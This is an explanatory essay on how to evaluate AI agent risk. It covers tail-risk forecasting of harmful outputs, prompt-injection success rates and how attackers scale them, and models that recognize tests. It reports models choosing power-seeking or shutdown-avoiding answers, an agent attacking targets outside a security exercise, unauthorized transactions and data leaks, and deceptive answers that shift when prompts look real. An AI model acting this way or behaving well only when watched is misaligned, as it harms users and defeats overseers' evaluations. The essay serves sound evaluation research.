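Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using older Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the highest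 values.

They also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase its power or keep it from being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

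A factor of ten is a wide margin for planning. If the forecast is one incident a month, the real number could be ten a month or about one a year. Such a forecast may still be enough to decide whether a release needs another safeguard, and it is far more informative than a test that found nothing.

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so a model may fail more often than predicted if people start using it for new kinds of work. They also assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range. The researchers checked this only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of queries go beyond what they checked. The forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers.

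*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query with fewer samples. The method, called importance sampling, draws answers from a model altered to make harmful ones more common, then corrects for the change. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of one. This can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

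All of these methods still require knowing which inputs occur in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Test items should not be weighted by how often they occur in ordinary use when someone is trying to make the agent fail. A web agent reads pages written by other people, some of whom may hide instructions in them to divert it from the user's task, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic notes that every page, embedded document and advertisement can carry such instructions. A particular wording may appear on no ordinary page, which would give it zero weight in a deployment-weighted score, but an attacker who finds that it works can put it on thousands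 of pages.

Averaging over kinds of attack is misleading for the same reason. Suppose an agent always resists nine techniques and always falls for a tenth. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth will succeed every time. So an evaluator should report the most successful attack within a stated limit on effort, such as the number of attempts. The test attacker should also adapt, since developers can train a model to resist a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic uses an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques.

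The success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts and on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

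If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The actual rise was much slower, which suggests that attempts succeeded almost immediately in some test scenarios and almost never in others. A developer would want to know which scenarios those were, but neither average identifies them.

When an agent resists every attack in a test, its true failure rate is still uncertain, as it is after any other test with no failures. The Decoder reports that attacks on the newer Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. The upper limit on the attack success rate in similar scenarios is 2.3%, but a cleverer attacker may use different ones. On a broader set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%.

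TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of OpenAI's tests, but adds that this isn't the probability of a breach in real use. The number of incidents also depends on how often attackers try and whether another safeguard stops the harm.

Suppose an agent opens one million pages a day and one in 100,000 contains an attack as strong as those in the tests. It meets 10 attacks a day, and with a 3.77% success rate, one succeeds about every three days. If attackers notice these successes and spread the attack to one page in 1,000, the agent suffers about 38 successful attacks a day with the same model. An evaluator can measure the success rate before release, but the number of attacks depends on attackers, who may respond to the release.

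### Ordinary and adversarial results for the same model

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra contains both kinds of result and compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The most ordinary inputs came from 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees, which each model continued in a simulated environment. An automatic monitor flagged actions at severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. One example is deleting cloud data without approval.

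Other tests were hard by design. In one, the models worked in email, sales and project management software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, though each task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran this test with and without a policy on when the agent should ask for confirmation. Another test used Gray Swan's attacks. In the most extreme test, the models attempted very difficult hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby.

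| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past coding tasks, severity 3 or higher | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |
| Difficult office tasks, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Difficult office tasks, without it | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Gray Swan attacks, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |
| Hardest hacking exercises with a planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |

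Sol's rates range from about one in 740 to more than one in two. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests don't represent normal traffic, and that Astra's 0% doesn't establish that it would respect every limit elsewhere. Likewise, Sol's 8.0% can't show that it would cause trouble in one of every 12 everyday office tasks.

The improvement from one model to the next also depends on the test. OpenAI states on its product page that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol in the "hardest business scenarios". A company can't expect 89% fewer incidents on that basis. In the coding simulation, which is closest to ordinary work, the reduction was 53%, and even that figure comes from OpenAI's employees, not customers.

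Low averages, in contrast, can understate risk. If 0.063% of tasks drew a severe flag, a company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a day would see about 63 severe flags daily. Astra's overall rate was 3.0% in the office tasks with the confirmation policy. It took no destructive actions, but it made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases and leaked data in 4.5%. A bank would care far more about those two rates than the average.

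Some tests are harder to classify because their inputs look ordinary. *SEAM*, a November 2026 benchmark, gives computer-using agents harmless instructions in situations with everyday hazards such as allergies or medication interactions. The agent can see the danger only by combining two facts that are harmless by themselves. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a system that searches for such cases, in which a model proposes possible harms, receives a score for each and tries to improve on its failures. Both can show that a normal request may end badly, but not how often it will, because the designers or the search process chose the situations. *SEAM* therefore does not compare its harm rates with those of other benchmarks, whose categories of harm differ.

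### Tests that models recognize as tests

Extreme scenarios often look artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labeled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real use. It could often recognize a test from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. These results show that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but they don't show that it behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

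A model that suspects it is being evaluated could look safer than it is if it behaves well only then, or less safe if it treats the scenario as a game. The UK's AI Security Institute met this problem when it gave Astra simulated security exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it believes that nothing is real, the runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

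Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure the effect by making test prompts look more like real ones. They started with 371 role-playing prompts, many of which gave the model a reason to lie. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored how much each prompt resembled real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote seven versions of each prompt that were more conversational, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, or the original if none scored higher.

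Rewriting the prompts raised the share that the probe classified as resembling real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes to the wording raised it only to 15.1%. The probe still classified almost three-quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests, but the behavior of most models changed a great deal.

| Model | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% → 55% | 6% → 22% | 0% → 22% |
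| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% → 55% | 6% → 19% | 3% → 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 55% → 26% | 6% → 38% | 38% → 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% → 40% | 15% → 20% | 22% → 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% → 70% | 6% → 14% | 2% → 17% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% → 76% | 13% → 15% | 8% → 10% |

On average, the models' deceptive answers were about 25 percentage points less frequent on the realistic prompts than on the original ones, while honest answers and refusals were each about 13 points more frequent. These results suggest that scores from test-style prompts are pessimistic, although Xiong and colleagues describe them as optimistic.

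The rewriting also changed the task, so the cause is uncertain. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. In the rewritten version, the employee asks the model for advice on what to tell the manager. A model could invent an excuse in the first case because it is playing its assigned role, and recommend honesty in the second because that is ordinary good advice, without considering whether it was being tested. The random rewrites don't resolve this, because the researchers used them to check the probe's scores and not the models' behavior. The study also covers only one set of prompts.

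A cleaner comparison would keep the task and the model's role the same and change only the signs of a test. For an agent that works by clicking, an evaluator could copy a real session up to the moment before a risky step and let the agent continue in a safe replica. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks works in much the same way, but it didn't fully prevent models from recognizing a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.
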